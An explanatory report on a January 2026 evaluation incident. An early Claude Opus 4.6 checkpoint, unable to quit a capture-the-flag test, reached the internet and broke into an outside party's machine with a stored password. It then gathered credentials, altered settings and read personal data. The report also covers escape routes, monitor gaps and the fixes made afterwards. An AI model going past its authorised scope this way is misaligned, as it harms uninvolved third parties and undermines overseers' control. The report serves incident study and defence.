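# The Anthropic model that used a stored password to gain administrator access during an evaluation

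## What kind of test was the model taking?

In January 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside party's computer during a test of its hacking skills. By Anthropic's account, the model knocked its target off the network by mistake, so it could not finish the exercise, and it could not quit because the quit command did not work. It then found a route to the open internet that should not have existed, got into the outside machine and found a password stored in a file. The password gave it administrator access, which meant control of the system, including its settings and other users' data. The model collected more credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that open a system), changed settings to make the machine easier to reach, and read one person's personal information. The session ended only when the model used up its text allowance. Anthropic found the case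 in August and published it on 9 September 2026. The stored-password case in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, is the same incident. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) summarises the passage, and the details match the September account.

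### Capture-the-flag exercises

The test was a capture-the-flag exercise, or CTF, a format that security professionals use for training and AI developers have adopted. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a July post about three similar incidents discovered earlier, describes the version that Claude models take. The model receives a fictional scenario and is told that a piece of secret text, the flag, is on another machine on the network. It must break into that machine and retrieve the text by whatever method it can find.

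Suppose a test builder sets up a server for an invented company, Harbour Lane Freight, and puts on it a file containing a single line, "heron-7391". The player starts on a second machine on the same small network. It checks which services the server offers, finds a staff login page, discovers that the page still accepts the factory password, logs in, searches the folders and reads the file. It submits the line, a program compares it with the right answer, and the exercise ends. This format is useful for measuring skill because grading takes no judgement and the line is hard to get without breaking in.

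Security testers call a system "in scope" if the player is allowed to attack it. At Harbour Lane only the one server is in scope, though a player would have to infer this from the story unless someone had written it down. Builders make their exercises realistic so that the results apply to real networks, and Anthropic pointed out in July that a realistic-looking target is therefore no clear sign that a player has gone out of scope.

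Suppose the Harbour Lane server goes offline halfway through the test. The model can no longer reach the flag, so it should report this and stop. But its score still depends on the flag, and the exercise favours a model that tries another way in. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post from late August 2026, Anthropic wrote that hacking tests "create selection pressure towards persistence and creativity" in getting around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. It added that when the target is offline, models often look for another way to complete the challenge, which makes them more likely to leave the intended scope.

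### Harness, sandbox and transcript

A language model on its own only produces text. To take a CTF, it needs an evaluation harness, software that gives it instructions, passes its commands to the machines, returns the results and ends the session. A session can end when the model finds the flag, gives a command to abandon the task, or reaches its token budget, a limit on how much text it may process. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) Anthropic used its own harness in January, and the command to abandon the task failed.

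The machines sit in a sandbox, a computing environment that its builders try to seal off from outside systems. This isolation makes it acceptable to tell a capable program to attack things. The July post names Irregular, an outside company, as the partner whose test environment was involved in the first three incidents. Anthropic wrote in September that the same partner had built the environment for the January test, and SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* also names Irregular in that case. Anthropic uses outside companies because they offer more varied scenarios than it could build alone and because they assess its models independently. The arrangement also divided responsibility, since the unintended internet connection was in the partner's environment and the broken quit command was in Anthropic's harness.

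Once a session starts, the model works in a loop with no human in it. It writes its reasoning, issues a command, reads the result and writes again. At Harbour Lane it might reason that the login page looks old and probably still has its factory password, try that password, see that the login succeeded and start thinking about folders. Anthropic calls the commands actions and numbers them. The reasoning for action 100 is what the model wrote between actions 99 and 100. The transcript is the complete record of reasoning, actions and results, and nearly everything known about the January incident comes from Anthropic's reading of one transcript.

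The test was long. Anthropic quotes reasoning from as late as action 1,576, and says that each of the runs behind its four incidents took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A single copy of the model did all of this without help from other AI agents.

A model's written reasoning, which researchers call the chain of thought, is useful evidence of why it acted, but it doesn't always include everything that affects what the model does next. Anthropic acknowledges this but still trusts the chain of thought and the model's answers to follow-up questions more than evidence from its other methods, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting these two sources.

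### Why the safeguards were off

Developers test a new model's hacking ability before release so they can decide what protections it needs. Anthropic began such tests in February 2025 with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Cybench, a set of 40 CTF challenges. As its models improved, it added harder tests, including CyberGym and ExploitBench, which measure whether a model can find previously unknown software flaws.

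The January test, like other hacking tests, ran without the cyber safeguards used on released Claude models. These safeguards are classifiers, programs that read the model's input and output in real time and block requests for things like malware or attack code. With them on, testers would mostly be measuring the filter. For Anthropic's September assessment, researchers ran the classifiers of several newer models over the transcripts of the other three incidents, but not the January one. Every classifier triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, while still on the instructions, because the instructions describe an offensive exercise. When the researchers scored only the models' actions, each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many from before the model had reached the internet. One flagged turn is enough to end a session, so hardly any capture-the-flag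 (CTF) exercise would get past its opening. Anthropic wrote in July that testing without the classifiers is safe only if the test environment is properly contained.

People easily confuse safety training with classifiers. A classifier is separate from the model, and an engineer can turn it off. Safety training changes the model itself, teaching it to refuse certain requests and respect certain limits, and those changes remain whichever filters are running. Developers also keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which lack this training, and sometimes use them in tests. The kind of model tested matters because a break-in by a helpful-only model would be weak evidence about the models the public uses, whereas a break-in by a safety-trained model means that the training failed to prevent it.

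Anthropic said in July that the models in the first three incidents had safety training and were not helpful-only versions. It made no such statement in its September account of the January case, so we don't know whether this model had safety training, or how much an early version would have received by that stage. Anthropic does discuss the model's conduct as a failure of alignment (roughly, of the model's acting as its developers intend), in the same terms as the other three. This is fairly weak evidence that the model was not helpful-only, since it would be strange to discuss a helpful-only model that way.

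### The model

Anthropic calls the model "an early checkpoint" of Claude Opus 4.6. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training, partly so that developers can go back to it. In February 2026, for instance, Anthropic noticed that another model, Claude Mythos Preview, had learned to game its rewards. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the gaming began.

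A checkpoint can behave differently from the released model. In September Anthropic published scores for what it calls biased reasoning, which means reading evidence selectively to justify what the model is doing. The scale runs from 1 to 10, and lower is better. For Claude Opus 5, a later model, the average fell from about 4.4 early in reinforcement learning (training by reward) to about 1.7 near its end. Anthropic gave no comparable scores from during Opus 4.6's training, but the finished model was among the worst of the eleven tested, so the rest of its training may not have fixed whatever was wrong in January.

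The finished version came out in February 2026, within weeks of the test. On 12 March METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but said it would have been less confident without the weeks of public use "without major incidents". The January break-in does not contradict this remark, which concerned the released model. Anthropic did not find the break-in until five months after METR's review.

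### The task and the prompt

Anthropic has not published the challenge. It has said that the challenge differed from those in the other three incidents but ran in the same partner's environment. The reasoning that Anthropic quotes or paraphrases gives a few more details. At action 1,576, the reasoning is about what "private network" means in the challenge description, so the description evidently used that phrase. At action 911, it is about whether a certain address belongs to the target or to just another Windows server nearby, which suggests that the target also ran Windows. These details are not enough to reconstruct the scenario or the builders' intended solution.

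According to Anthropic, the prompt, the written instructions that the model received at the start, told the model that it was working in a simulation and had no internet access. Because of the configuration error, it did have internet access. The prompt also lacked a list of the systems in scope and any limits on where the model could look for the flag, both of which one might expect it to include. A player at Harbour Lane with the same instructions would know there was a flag to find and believe there was no internet access, but would have no instruction to attack only this server.

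The line about the internet, "You do not have internet access," was also only a description of the model's surroundings. Once a model finds a working connection, that line is wrong and gives no further guidance, but an instruction such as "You should not access the internet" would still apply. Anthropic drew this distinction in August, when it asked outside testers to phrase boundaries as instructions and to state in every prompt what is in and out of scope.

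It is unclear how much a scope list would have changed. In July, Anthropic thought a clear one would probably have kept its models off the internet, but a later experiment gives some reason for doubt. Researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5, the model in one of the other incidents, from points close to its harmful actions and added a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Anthropic found that the model stopped 90% of the time when the message came right before its next move, 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier, and never without the message. A rule at the start of a session that runs past 1,500 actions would be much further back than three turns. However, the restarted model was already close to doing harm, and a rule present from the first action might keep a model from getting that far. Anthropic has not reported running either version of the experiment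 on the January checkpoint.

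## What did the model do, step by step?

The sequence of events comes from two paragraphs of Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the September report on all four break-ins. For the other three, Anthropic also made timelines that link each stage to a numbered action, and it released the transcript of one. It has done neither for the January session, so we know the order of the main events fairly well but can only estimate when in the session most of them happened.

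### The target drops off the network

The trouble started when the model gave its target an IP address that conflicted with another machine's. An IP address is the number used to reach a machine on a network, and two machines on the same network normally can't share one.

Suppose the Harbour Lane network has a freight server at 10.0.0.8, which holds the flag, and a backup machine at 10.0.0.9. The player has been sending commands to 10.0.0.8, but then mistakenly changes the freight server's address to 10.0.0.9. No machine now has the old address, so commands sent there fail, and commands sent to 10.0.0.9 may reach the backup machine, which had that address first. Some operating systems also stop using an address when they detect a duplicate, so the freight server may lose its network connection completely. The flag is still on the freight server's disk, but the player can't get to it.

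This is hard to undo remotely, because restoring the old address means sending the server a command, and commands no longer reach it. In a real office, someone would correct the setting at the server's keyboard. The model couldn't do that, and no human was there to reset the server for it.

Anthropic says the model changed the target's address by accident, which is plausible because the change left the model without a route to the flag. It is less clear how the model came to set the address. That requires some control over the target, or over whatever assigns addresses on the network, so the model had probably already made some progress with the exercise.

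### Eight attempts to stop

The model recognised that the exercise was now impossible and gave the command to abandon it, but a fault in the harness made the command fail. If the command had worked, the session would have ended before the model entered anyone else's machine. Anthropic counted seven more attempts to give up across the transcript.

Anthropic hasn't said when those seven attempts to end the session happened. If they all came before the model reached the internet, it looked elsewhere only after they had failed. If some came after the break-in, the model was trying to leave while it controlled an outsider's system, and it went back to work there after each failed attempt. The phrase "across the transcript" fits the second reading slightly better but isn't conclusive. We also don't know whether the model repeated the same command in the later attempts or tried other ways of ending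 the session.

The model took at least 1,576 actions and tried to stop only about once in every 200. The broken command kept the session open, but it didn't force the model to attack anything. The model could have reported that the target was down and then run harmless commands until its token budget ran out, but it kept looking for the flag.

### From the exercise to the internet

After the first failed attempt to quit, the model looked for other ways to reach its target, but none worked. Anthropic describes these as in scope, a judgement it must have made afterwards, since the prompt had set no scope. In the Harbour Lane example, a player might try to reach the freight server through the backup machine.

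It then started exploring its surroundings and found a way out to the internet. Another Claude model, an internal research model, took the same route in one of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, and Anthropic described the route more fully in that case. The research model had no direct connection to the internet, but the machines it was attacking did, and it could send its traffic through them. If the January model left in the same way, it went through a machine inside the exercise, presumably not its original target, which it could no longer reach.

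A date in the research model's written reasoning suggests that it was working in June 2026, so the route the January model had found was still usable about five months later.

The working connection contradicted the prompt, but the model continued. It found a third party's machine that it could access, and wrote that it believed this third party was part of the exercise.

### The password and what followed

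Anthropic has not explained how the model got into the machine or how much it could initially do there. The model found a file on the machine that listed a password, and it used the password to gain administrator access. Its initial access must therefore have fallen short of full control.

An administrator account allows much more than an ordinary one. A dispatcher at Harbour Lane might have an ordinary account on the freight server, which lets them open their own files and use the booking program. They can't read the payroll folder, create an account for a friend or change which outside connections the server accepts. An administrator can do all of this, because someone has to set up accounts and fix things that break. An intruder with the dispatcher's password sees roughly what the dispatcher sees, and may lose that access when the dispatcher changes the password. With the administrator's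 password, an intruder can read everyone's files and set up a second way in, which may keep working after the password changes.

Finding a password in a file takes little skill. People often leave passwords in files for convenience, for instance so that a program can log in automatically. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the builder often plants such a file as a clue and expects the player to use the password, but using it on the third party's machine was an unauthorised login.

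The model also collected more credentials, changed settings so that the machine was easier to get into, and read personal information about an individual connected with the owner. Anthropic lists these actions without saying whether they happened strictly in that order.

Anthropic has not disclosed what the credentials opened or whether the model used them, so it is unclear how far they extended the break-in. A password for a second program on the same machine would have added little to administrator access, but a key to the owner's email or online storage could have let the model into other systems.

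Of the three, only the change to the settings altered the machine. It may have outlasted the session, because ending a test does not restore the settings on someone else's machine. Anthropic has not said what the model changed. Some changes, such as adding a secret login, help only the intruder who makes them, while others, such as accepting connections from anywhere, also help later intruders. Anthropic contacted the owner only after the August discovery, at least six months after the change, and has not said whether the altered settings were still in place by then.

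Whatever a language model reads also ends up in its transcript. By reading the person's information, the model therefore copied it from the owner's machine into the records of the test. Anthropic hasn't described the information or said whether it has since deleted its copy.

All of this is consistent with a search for the flag, since a player who thinks the flag is somewhere on a group of machines will want more passwords and a more convenient connection. Anthropic found that in all four incidents the models kept to the exercise they had been given and did not try to hide evidence of what they had done. The model's activity ended only when its token budget ran out. By then it had not found the flag, decided to leave the machine alone, or managed to quit, and no person had stepped in.

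### When it happened

Anthropic quotes the model's written reasoning at four points, which give a rough idea of the timing.

At action 904, the model thought that some machines it had come across were probably not part of its challenge and could be random "cloud instances", meaning computers rented from a cloud provider. Its question about the Windows server came seven actions later and concerned a public IP address, one reachable over the internet, so the model had probably got outside the exercise by then. It was also wondering whether a credential it had already captured would work on that server. Anthropic does not say where the credential came from. The break-in was already under way at action 911 if the model had taken the credential from the third party's machine, but it may not have started if the credential came from a machine in the exercise.

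By action 1,271 the model was examining a group of machines in a virtual private cloud, a part of a cloud provider's network reserved for one customer. They had all started at the same time, which the model took as a sign that someone had just set them up for the exercise. Start times are normally visible to people who can list a customer's machines, so the model may have been able to see into somebody's cloud account. This is an inference from one remark, and Anthropic has not confirmed it.

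The last quotation, from action 1,576, is about whether one of the machines held the flag, so the model was still searching at that point. The session went on for at least a little longer, but Anthropic has not given the total number of actions.

Anthropic has not given the length of this session either. The seven runs behind the four incidents each lasted between 10 and 34 hours (one of the other incidents consisted of four runs). If the model worked at an even pace and the session ended soon after action 1,576, the actions from 904 onwards took a little over two-fifths of the total time, or somewhere between 4 and 15 hours. The real figure could be well outside this range, because some actions take much longer than others and the session may have continued long after the last quoted action. Even so, the model probably spent hours on or around other people's systems.

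### What is known about the breached system

Anthropic has not named the system's owner or given the owner's country or line of business. The owner was probably an organisation, since Anthropic refers to a person "associated with" it, and SecurityWeek calls it an unnamed organisation.

It is slightly unclear whether the model attacked only one third party. Anthropic describes one machine, one third party and one "affected party" that it notified. But Anthropic also writes of the model attacking "third-party systems" in the heading of the same passage, and breaking into "third parties" in a diagram earlier in the report. One owner with several machines would explain "systems" but not so easily "parties", though a one-line caption for a whole incident is more likely to be loose than the fuller description. The model probably attacked only one third party, possibly on more than one machine.

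The kind of account the password opened is also unknown. Administrator access can cover a single computer or a cloud account that controls many computers, and the break-in would be much larger if it was a cloud account. SecurityWeek's report that the model altered "account settings" is weak evidence of a cloud account, because the word "account" is probably a paraphrase. SecurityWeek was summarising Anthropic, which mentioned only the system's settings.

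The model mentioned cloud machines and a Windows server when it was considering them, but Anthropic has not linked any of them to the machine with the password file. The breached machine may have been one of them, but the model's remarks don't show that it was a Windows server or a cloud machine.

Anthropic may be sharing few details to protect the owner. In July, it said it released only one transcript from the first three incidents to protect the affected organisations. A detailed account of the January break-in could help others identify the owner and look for the same weaknesses.

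Anthropic does not mention any deleted data or interruption to the owner's service in the January incident. It did report both kinds of problem in the incident involving Claude Opus 4.7, where the model deleted a user's account and the company's system later stopped responding, so the omission is some reason to think that nothing similar happened in January. However, Anthropic examined the January transcript less closely and has not ruled it out.

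## Which failures let the model reach an outside system, and what has been changed?

Anthropic believes that none of its four break-ins would have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. This is almost certainly true of the January case, because the model couldn't have reached an outsider's machine without a connection. The quit command also failed, the prompt set no boundaries, no live check stopped the session, and the model kept going when it could have waited.

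### The open connection

The connection was in Irregular's environment, but both companies had a part in leaving it open. In July Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" between the two, and also described a misconfiguration that neither had noticed. A misunderstanding suggests that the companies had different ideas about whether the test should have internet access, which is a slightly different mistake from getting a setting wrong.

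Irregular's August 2026 statement, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, leaves unclear whether the model had internet access because of a wrong setting or a misunderstanding about the setup. Irregular wrote that access was "unintentionally made available", which sounds like a wrong setting. But it also argued that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, and promised to agree each challenge's setup with customers more clearly to prevent misunderstandings. OpenAI (2026), whose models also got online through a misconfigured Irregular environment, described its tests there as "intended to be isolated from the internet".

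Either company could have caught the mistake. Anthropic acknowledged that carefully checking every route to the internet would have helped. Checking only the model's own machine might not have been enough, because the January model probably reached the internet through another machine in the exercise. A tester could have tried to open a web page from the model's machine, failed, and concluded that the sandbox had no internet access.

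No barrier separated the models from outside systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) carries a correction saying that, by Anthropic's account, the models in the first three incidents did not "escape". Closing the outside connection alone would have prevented the January break-in.

### The broken quit command

The faulty harness was Anthropic's. A working quit command would very probably have prevented the break-in, but the connection would have stayed open, so a model that never tried to quit could still have reached an outside system.

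Anthropic has some experimental evidence on how much a working exit helps, from the internal research model in the June incident, whose target also disappeared partway through the test. Anthropic replayed parts of that session with a new instruction that let the model give a reason and end the task without penalty if it thought a failure in its environment had made the task impossible. When the replay began at the point where the model found its target was down, the model quit within four turns every time. When the replay began later, while the model was reasoning about whether the internet it had reached was real, the model quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. An exit seems to work best before a model is deeply engaged in finding another way to finish.

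Anthropic did not say in September whether it had repaired the quit command. Its August rules for outside testers don't require a working one, perhaps because it wrote them mainly in response to the three July cases, none of which it blamed on a failure of that command.

### Tasks with no solution and no exit

The January model could neither solve its exercise nor quit, so it had a large token budget left and no permitted way to make progress. This situation poses a different hazard from a test that is only hard.

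Suppose the Harbour Lane server goes offline while the player still has thirty things left to try inside the exercise. A player who can quit might give up after ten. One who can't may try all thirty, and after that anything new to try is outside the exercise. That player could end up attacking a stranger's system without being any more reckless than the first.

The extra time also matters, because a small risk per action can become a large one when a session can't end. If a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning to an outside system at each action, the chance that it would do so at least once would be about 10% over 100 actions and about 63% over 1,000. The real chance per action is unknown and surely changes during a session.

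Another experiment with the research model suggests that recognising the real internet doesn't remove this hazard. Anthropic replayed the period in which the model was deciding whether its surroundings were real, but showed it only unambiguous evidence that they were. The model never attacked the real systems, but it always began looking for other targets that might be simulated. Anthropic concluded that a model with a strong drive to finish and no way to quit would be prone to mistaking a real target for a simulated one.

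Since August, Anthropic has asked outside testers to confirm before a run that a challenge is solvable in principle. This probably wouldn't have helped in January, because the challenge seems to have become impossible only when the model knocked its target off the network. The research model's target also shut down mid-session, because someone had configured it to run for only 24 hours. Catching these cases would require checking the target during the test, such as with a program that contacts it every minute and ends the session if it gets no answer.

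### The prompt

Anthropic described the prompts in the first three incidents as its own. The January prompt closely resembled them, so Anthropic probably wrote that one too. Irregular may have supplied some of the text, since it wrote that the instructions in one of its tests included the target's name and internal addresses.

Another set of tests gives more reason to doubt that a clear scope would have been enough. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran hacking exercises with prompts that named the permitted networks and ruled out several other systems. According to OpenAI, AISI still identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test's scope, two of them involving an OpenAI model. AISI had given the models internet access so that they could download tools, but it hadn't told them what they were allowed to do online. It thinks this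 may have contributed to the events.

An outright prohibition may work better than a list of targets. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 session, the model kept interacting with the real company's system about 69% of the time. It never continued when Anthropic added a note from the operator saying that access was prohibited, though it read this note partway through its attack rather than at the start of the session.

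### No live check

Both companies could have watched the session. Anthropic wrote in August that it had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It said it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment, so there was little else to stop a model from reaching outside systems if that configuration was wrong.

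Irregular argued that hacking tests are hard to monitor because the logs are full of attacks that belong to the exercise, and most existing tools flag those too. It said incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Justin Elze, chief technology officer of the security consultancy TrustedSec, said Irregular should have solved this problem before offering its services.

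In a test that should have no internet access, a monitor can first check whether any machine is exchanging data with a public address. This check doesn't require telling a permitted attack from a forbidden one, which Irregular rightly says is difficult.

A live check would have prevented the January break-in if it had blocked the first connection to the internet. If it had alerted a person instead, it might only have limited the damage. In the AISI case, the test started on 25 July, security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. OpenAI doesn't say in its account when the unauthorised activity began, so the delay before detection is unclear. The January session lasted at most about 34 hours, so an alarm that took two days would have come after it ended.

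### The model's decision to go on

Anthropic trained the model, so it is also responsible for the model's choice to keep going. It was slow to give this failure much weight. In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to a harness and operations failure than an alignment failure. In September, it wrote that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It still called the configuration error the proximate cause, but added, "Ultimately, Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail."

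Better behaviour by the model would have been enough to prevent the break-in, but testers can't yet rely on that. Anthropic saw no warning of misconduct this severe in its pre-release tests. Those tests had never included a hacking exercise that contained both signs that it was simulated and signs that it was real, and that had no intended solution within its scope. Anthropic has since added impossible exercises of this kind, and it also trains models to stop when a task can't be done.

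### What changed between July and October

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began reviewing old transcripts and found some in which Claude might have reached the internet. It notified Irregular four days later and, before anyone had found the January break-in, said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

On 31 August Anthropic announced a larger set of changes. The most relevant is a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. In January this could have made up for the broken quit command by ending the session when the model got online.

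Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal hacking tests into more strongly isolated sandboxes and used its own models to look for ways to escape them. It checked transcripts from recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox software to reach something forbidden. It did find several configuration errors that models had exploited, but none had led to a break-in elsewhere. It also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of AI agents.

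Outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must now limit the sandbox's connections to the model itself by default, and verify this limit before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to break out under close human supervision before the real test starts. A live monitor given the scope set out in the prompt must alert a person and end the run if the model goes beyond that scope. Anthropic had resumed both internal and external cyber evaluations by the time it published these rules.

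The August post also says that Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The move was part of a company-wide security effort that began in early April, before Anthropic knew about any of the break-ins. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer. Anthropic acknowledged that the effort had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all".

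On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described other cases, in which Claude had, for example, submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic considered these much less severe than the four break-ins, but still suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension would last until the company could guarantee control of its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026). It is unclear whether Anthropic has restored access since.

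The suspension might not have prevented the January break-in. Anthropic already believed that the January test had no internet access, so it would not have known there was a connection to switch off. The August checks are more relevant to that problem. It's also unclear whether "internal evaluations" would include a test that Anthropic runs with its own harness in a partner's environment.

### Irregular's response

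In August, Irregular said it had disabled the affected evaluation, added safeguards and resolved the problem before the first public disclosure on 30 July. If this fix closed the route the research model used in June, it also closed the route the January model used. Irregular also said it would expand manual review of what models do in its tests and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment.

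Irregular also wrote that the public disclosures all concerned one underlying issue from a single test scenario and were "not materially separate incidents". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record that a shared cause doesn't turn several incidents into one. After Irregular published its statement, Anthropic disclosed the January case, which also counts against the single-scenario explanation because that break-in happened in a different challenge from the other three.

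Woodward also complained that Irregular gave no dates for its fixes, named no one responsible for them and offered no way for outsiders to verify them. Irregular has promised a white paper on running these tests safely, but has not said when it will publish it.

### Would Anthropic's safeguards have caught it?

Anthropic also tested the classifier behind auto mode, a setting in its programming tool Claude Code that lets the model act with less human approval. The classifier checks proposed actions and blocks those it flags as dangerous, after which the model can try something else. Like the cyber classifier tests, these tests covered only the first three incidents. The auto mode classifier would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. The January session most resembled the research model's, since both models lost their target and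 left by the same route. This is some reason to doubt that auto mode would have stopped the January model, though only a test on its own transcript could settle the question.

A separate monitor that reviews transcripts after the fact would have flagged two of the three incidents and probably missed the one involving Mythos 5. Its flags could have come too late to prevent a break-in, but Anthropic might have learned of the January case months earlier.

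The new blocking classifier is the change most likely to prevent a repeat, because Anthropic designed it to run during hacking tests. Anthropic says it reliably catches the behaviour seen in the incidents, but gave no detection rate and did not say whether it had tried the classifier on the January transcript. Anthropic built the classifier after the July discoveries, so success on those transcripts is weaker evidence that it would catch a model reaching an outside system in a new way.

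## How was the incident found, and what did the IPO filing disclose?

The transcript of the January break-in was in Anthropic's records for at least six months before anyone recognised what it contained. Anthropic started looking for such cases because of a disclosure by OpenAI, and found this one while preparing for an outside review by METR.

### The July review

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated test environment and had then reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic began checking whether Claude had also reached the internet from tests that should have been isolated. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which it thought this was possible. By the following day it had identified three break-ins, which it disclosed on 30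 July.

Anthropic wrote in that post that the earliest incidents dated to April. That date was about three months too late because the January case had not yet been discovered.

By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the activity, so Anthropic could not rely on victims' complaints to learn about break-ins. It has not said whether the owner of the machine in the January case noticed anything before Anthropic got in touch.

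### Why the first scan missed the January case

Anthropic said in September that it had relied on an "agentic search" because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. It did not describe the method further. In general, an agentic search is one in which an AI model decides where to look, what to search for and when to stop, whereas an ordinary program would go through every file on a list. Anthropic's search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access, and the January session was in that set.

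Suppose Anthropic had run the Harbour Lane exercise 500 times and stored 450 transcripts in a folder under the partner's name and the other 50 in a folder under an old model's name. Someone asks an AI agent to find every run that might have had internet access. The agent opens the first folder, sees that the runs qualify and returns a list of 450. The list looks complete, and even a careful reading of those 450 transcripts would not reveal anything about the other 50.

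The January search probably failed in this way, while selecting which transcripts to read. Anthropic says the 141,006 runs were those in which it believed Claude could have got online, and that it later learned the runs in the overlooked transcripts had access too. But the wording could also mean that the January transcript was among the 141,006 and the agent failed to recognise a break-in. That would be more worrying, because it would cast doubt on the result for every other run in the review.

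It is still odd that the search missed these transcripts. The January test ran in an environment built by Irregular, like the three cases Anthropic had just found, and the model left by the same route as the internal research model. Once Anthropic knew about those cases, an obvious next step was to collect every test it had run in Irregular's environments. Anthropic hasn't said whether it tried this in July.

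### The August discovery

In August, Anthropic noticed the overlooked set while assembling transcripts to share with METR. It scanned the set and found the January break-in. Without METR's review, Anthropic might have found the case much later or not at all.

Anthropic has not said exactly when it found the case. It had presumably done so by 31 August, when it published its post about new security measures, but the introduction to that post mentions only the three incidents from July. Anthropic may have wanted to notify the machine's owner or finish checking the transcript before publishing the case, which it did on 9 September.

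### The search of 481 million transcripts

After finding the January case, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as in July. These included all the transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests its models for dangerous abilities. They also included many evaluations unrelated to hacking, records from reinforcement learning, and logs of subagents, which are copies of a model that each do part of a larger job.

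The first stage picked out transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses. The machines at Harbour Lane have addresses beginning with 10, a range reserved for private networks, so a transcript that contained only those addresses would not reach the second stage. A transcript with a public address would, even if the model had only seen the address in a manual.

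About 9.2 million transcripts passed, or just under 2%, and Anthropic then had Claude review them. One person spending a minute on each would need about 77 years of full-time work, so some automated review was unavoidable.

The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is fairly good evidence that the records Anthropic searched don't contain many similar cases, but weaker evidence that they contain none. Anthropic already knew about the four incidents when it designed the search, and four is a small number to test a search on. If a search had a one-in-five chance of missing each incident, independent of the others, it would still find all four about 41% of the time.

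Using Claude as the reviewer also carries a risk, because a model's written reasoning can mislead another model that reads it. Anthropic's after-the-fact monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case for this reason, since that model had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. The large search did catch that case, so it was less vulnerable to this problem in at least one instance. Anthropic has not published its instructions to the reviewing model or an estimate of how often that model misses a case.

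Anthropic found three of the four incidents in the July review and the fourth among the transcripts it was preparing for METR. It ran a search of 481 million transcripts afterwards. The Next Web's September article *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* is therefore slightly wrong to report that Anthropic had to scan that many to find the four incidents.

### How long the case went unnoticed

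Anthropic has given only the months of the session and the discovery, so the delays can be calculated only as ranges.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the session |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic begins its first review | 23 July | 173–203 |
| Anthropic finds the January case | August | 182–242 |
| Anthropic publishes the case | 9 September | 221–251 |
| Anthropic files its S-1 publicly | 26 October | 268–298 |

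Anthropic therefore found the break-in six to eight months after it happened, and the public learned of it after seven to eight months. The earliest of the July incidents went unnoticed for about three to four months.

Between 9 and 39 days passed from discovery to publication, compared with six days for the July incidents. Anthropic spent part of this time assessing the earlier cases in more detail, and it published that assessment in the same post. Most of the delay between the incident and its publication came before the discovery, when nobody was reading the transcript.

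### METR's investigation

In July Anthropic said it was discussing an independent review with METR that would give METR all the transcripts and let it run the models involved. By 9 September the two had signed an agreement. Anthropic said METR would have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and to employees, who could share confidential information with it. The investigation includes the January case.

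Access to other transcripts matters because the finding that there were no further cases as severe comes from Anthropic's own search. METR could independently check a sample of them. If it can also run the January checkpoint, it could do the replay experiments that Anthropic did only for the other three incidents.

The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary. Anthropic did not give a start date, but an eight-week period starting at the announcement would have ended on 4 November. METR does not appear to have published any findings on the four incidents by 5 December, and it is unclear whether the investigation is still running.

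METR published two other reviews of Anthropic during this period, which readers could easily mistake for the incident investigation. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), is dated 20 October. They based it solely on a risk report Anthropic wrote in August and called it "relatively lightweight".

The other was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), about how much AI is speeding up research at the company. METR had far more access for this study, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence it had left out.

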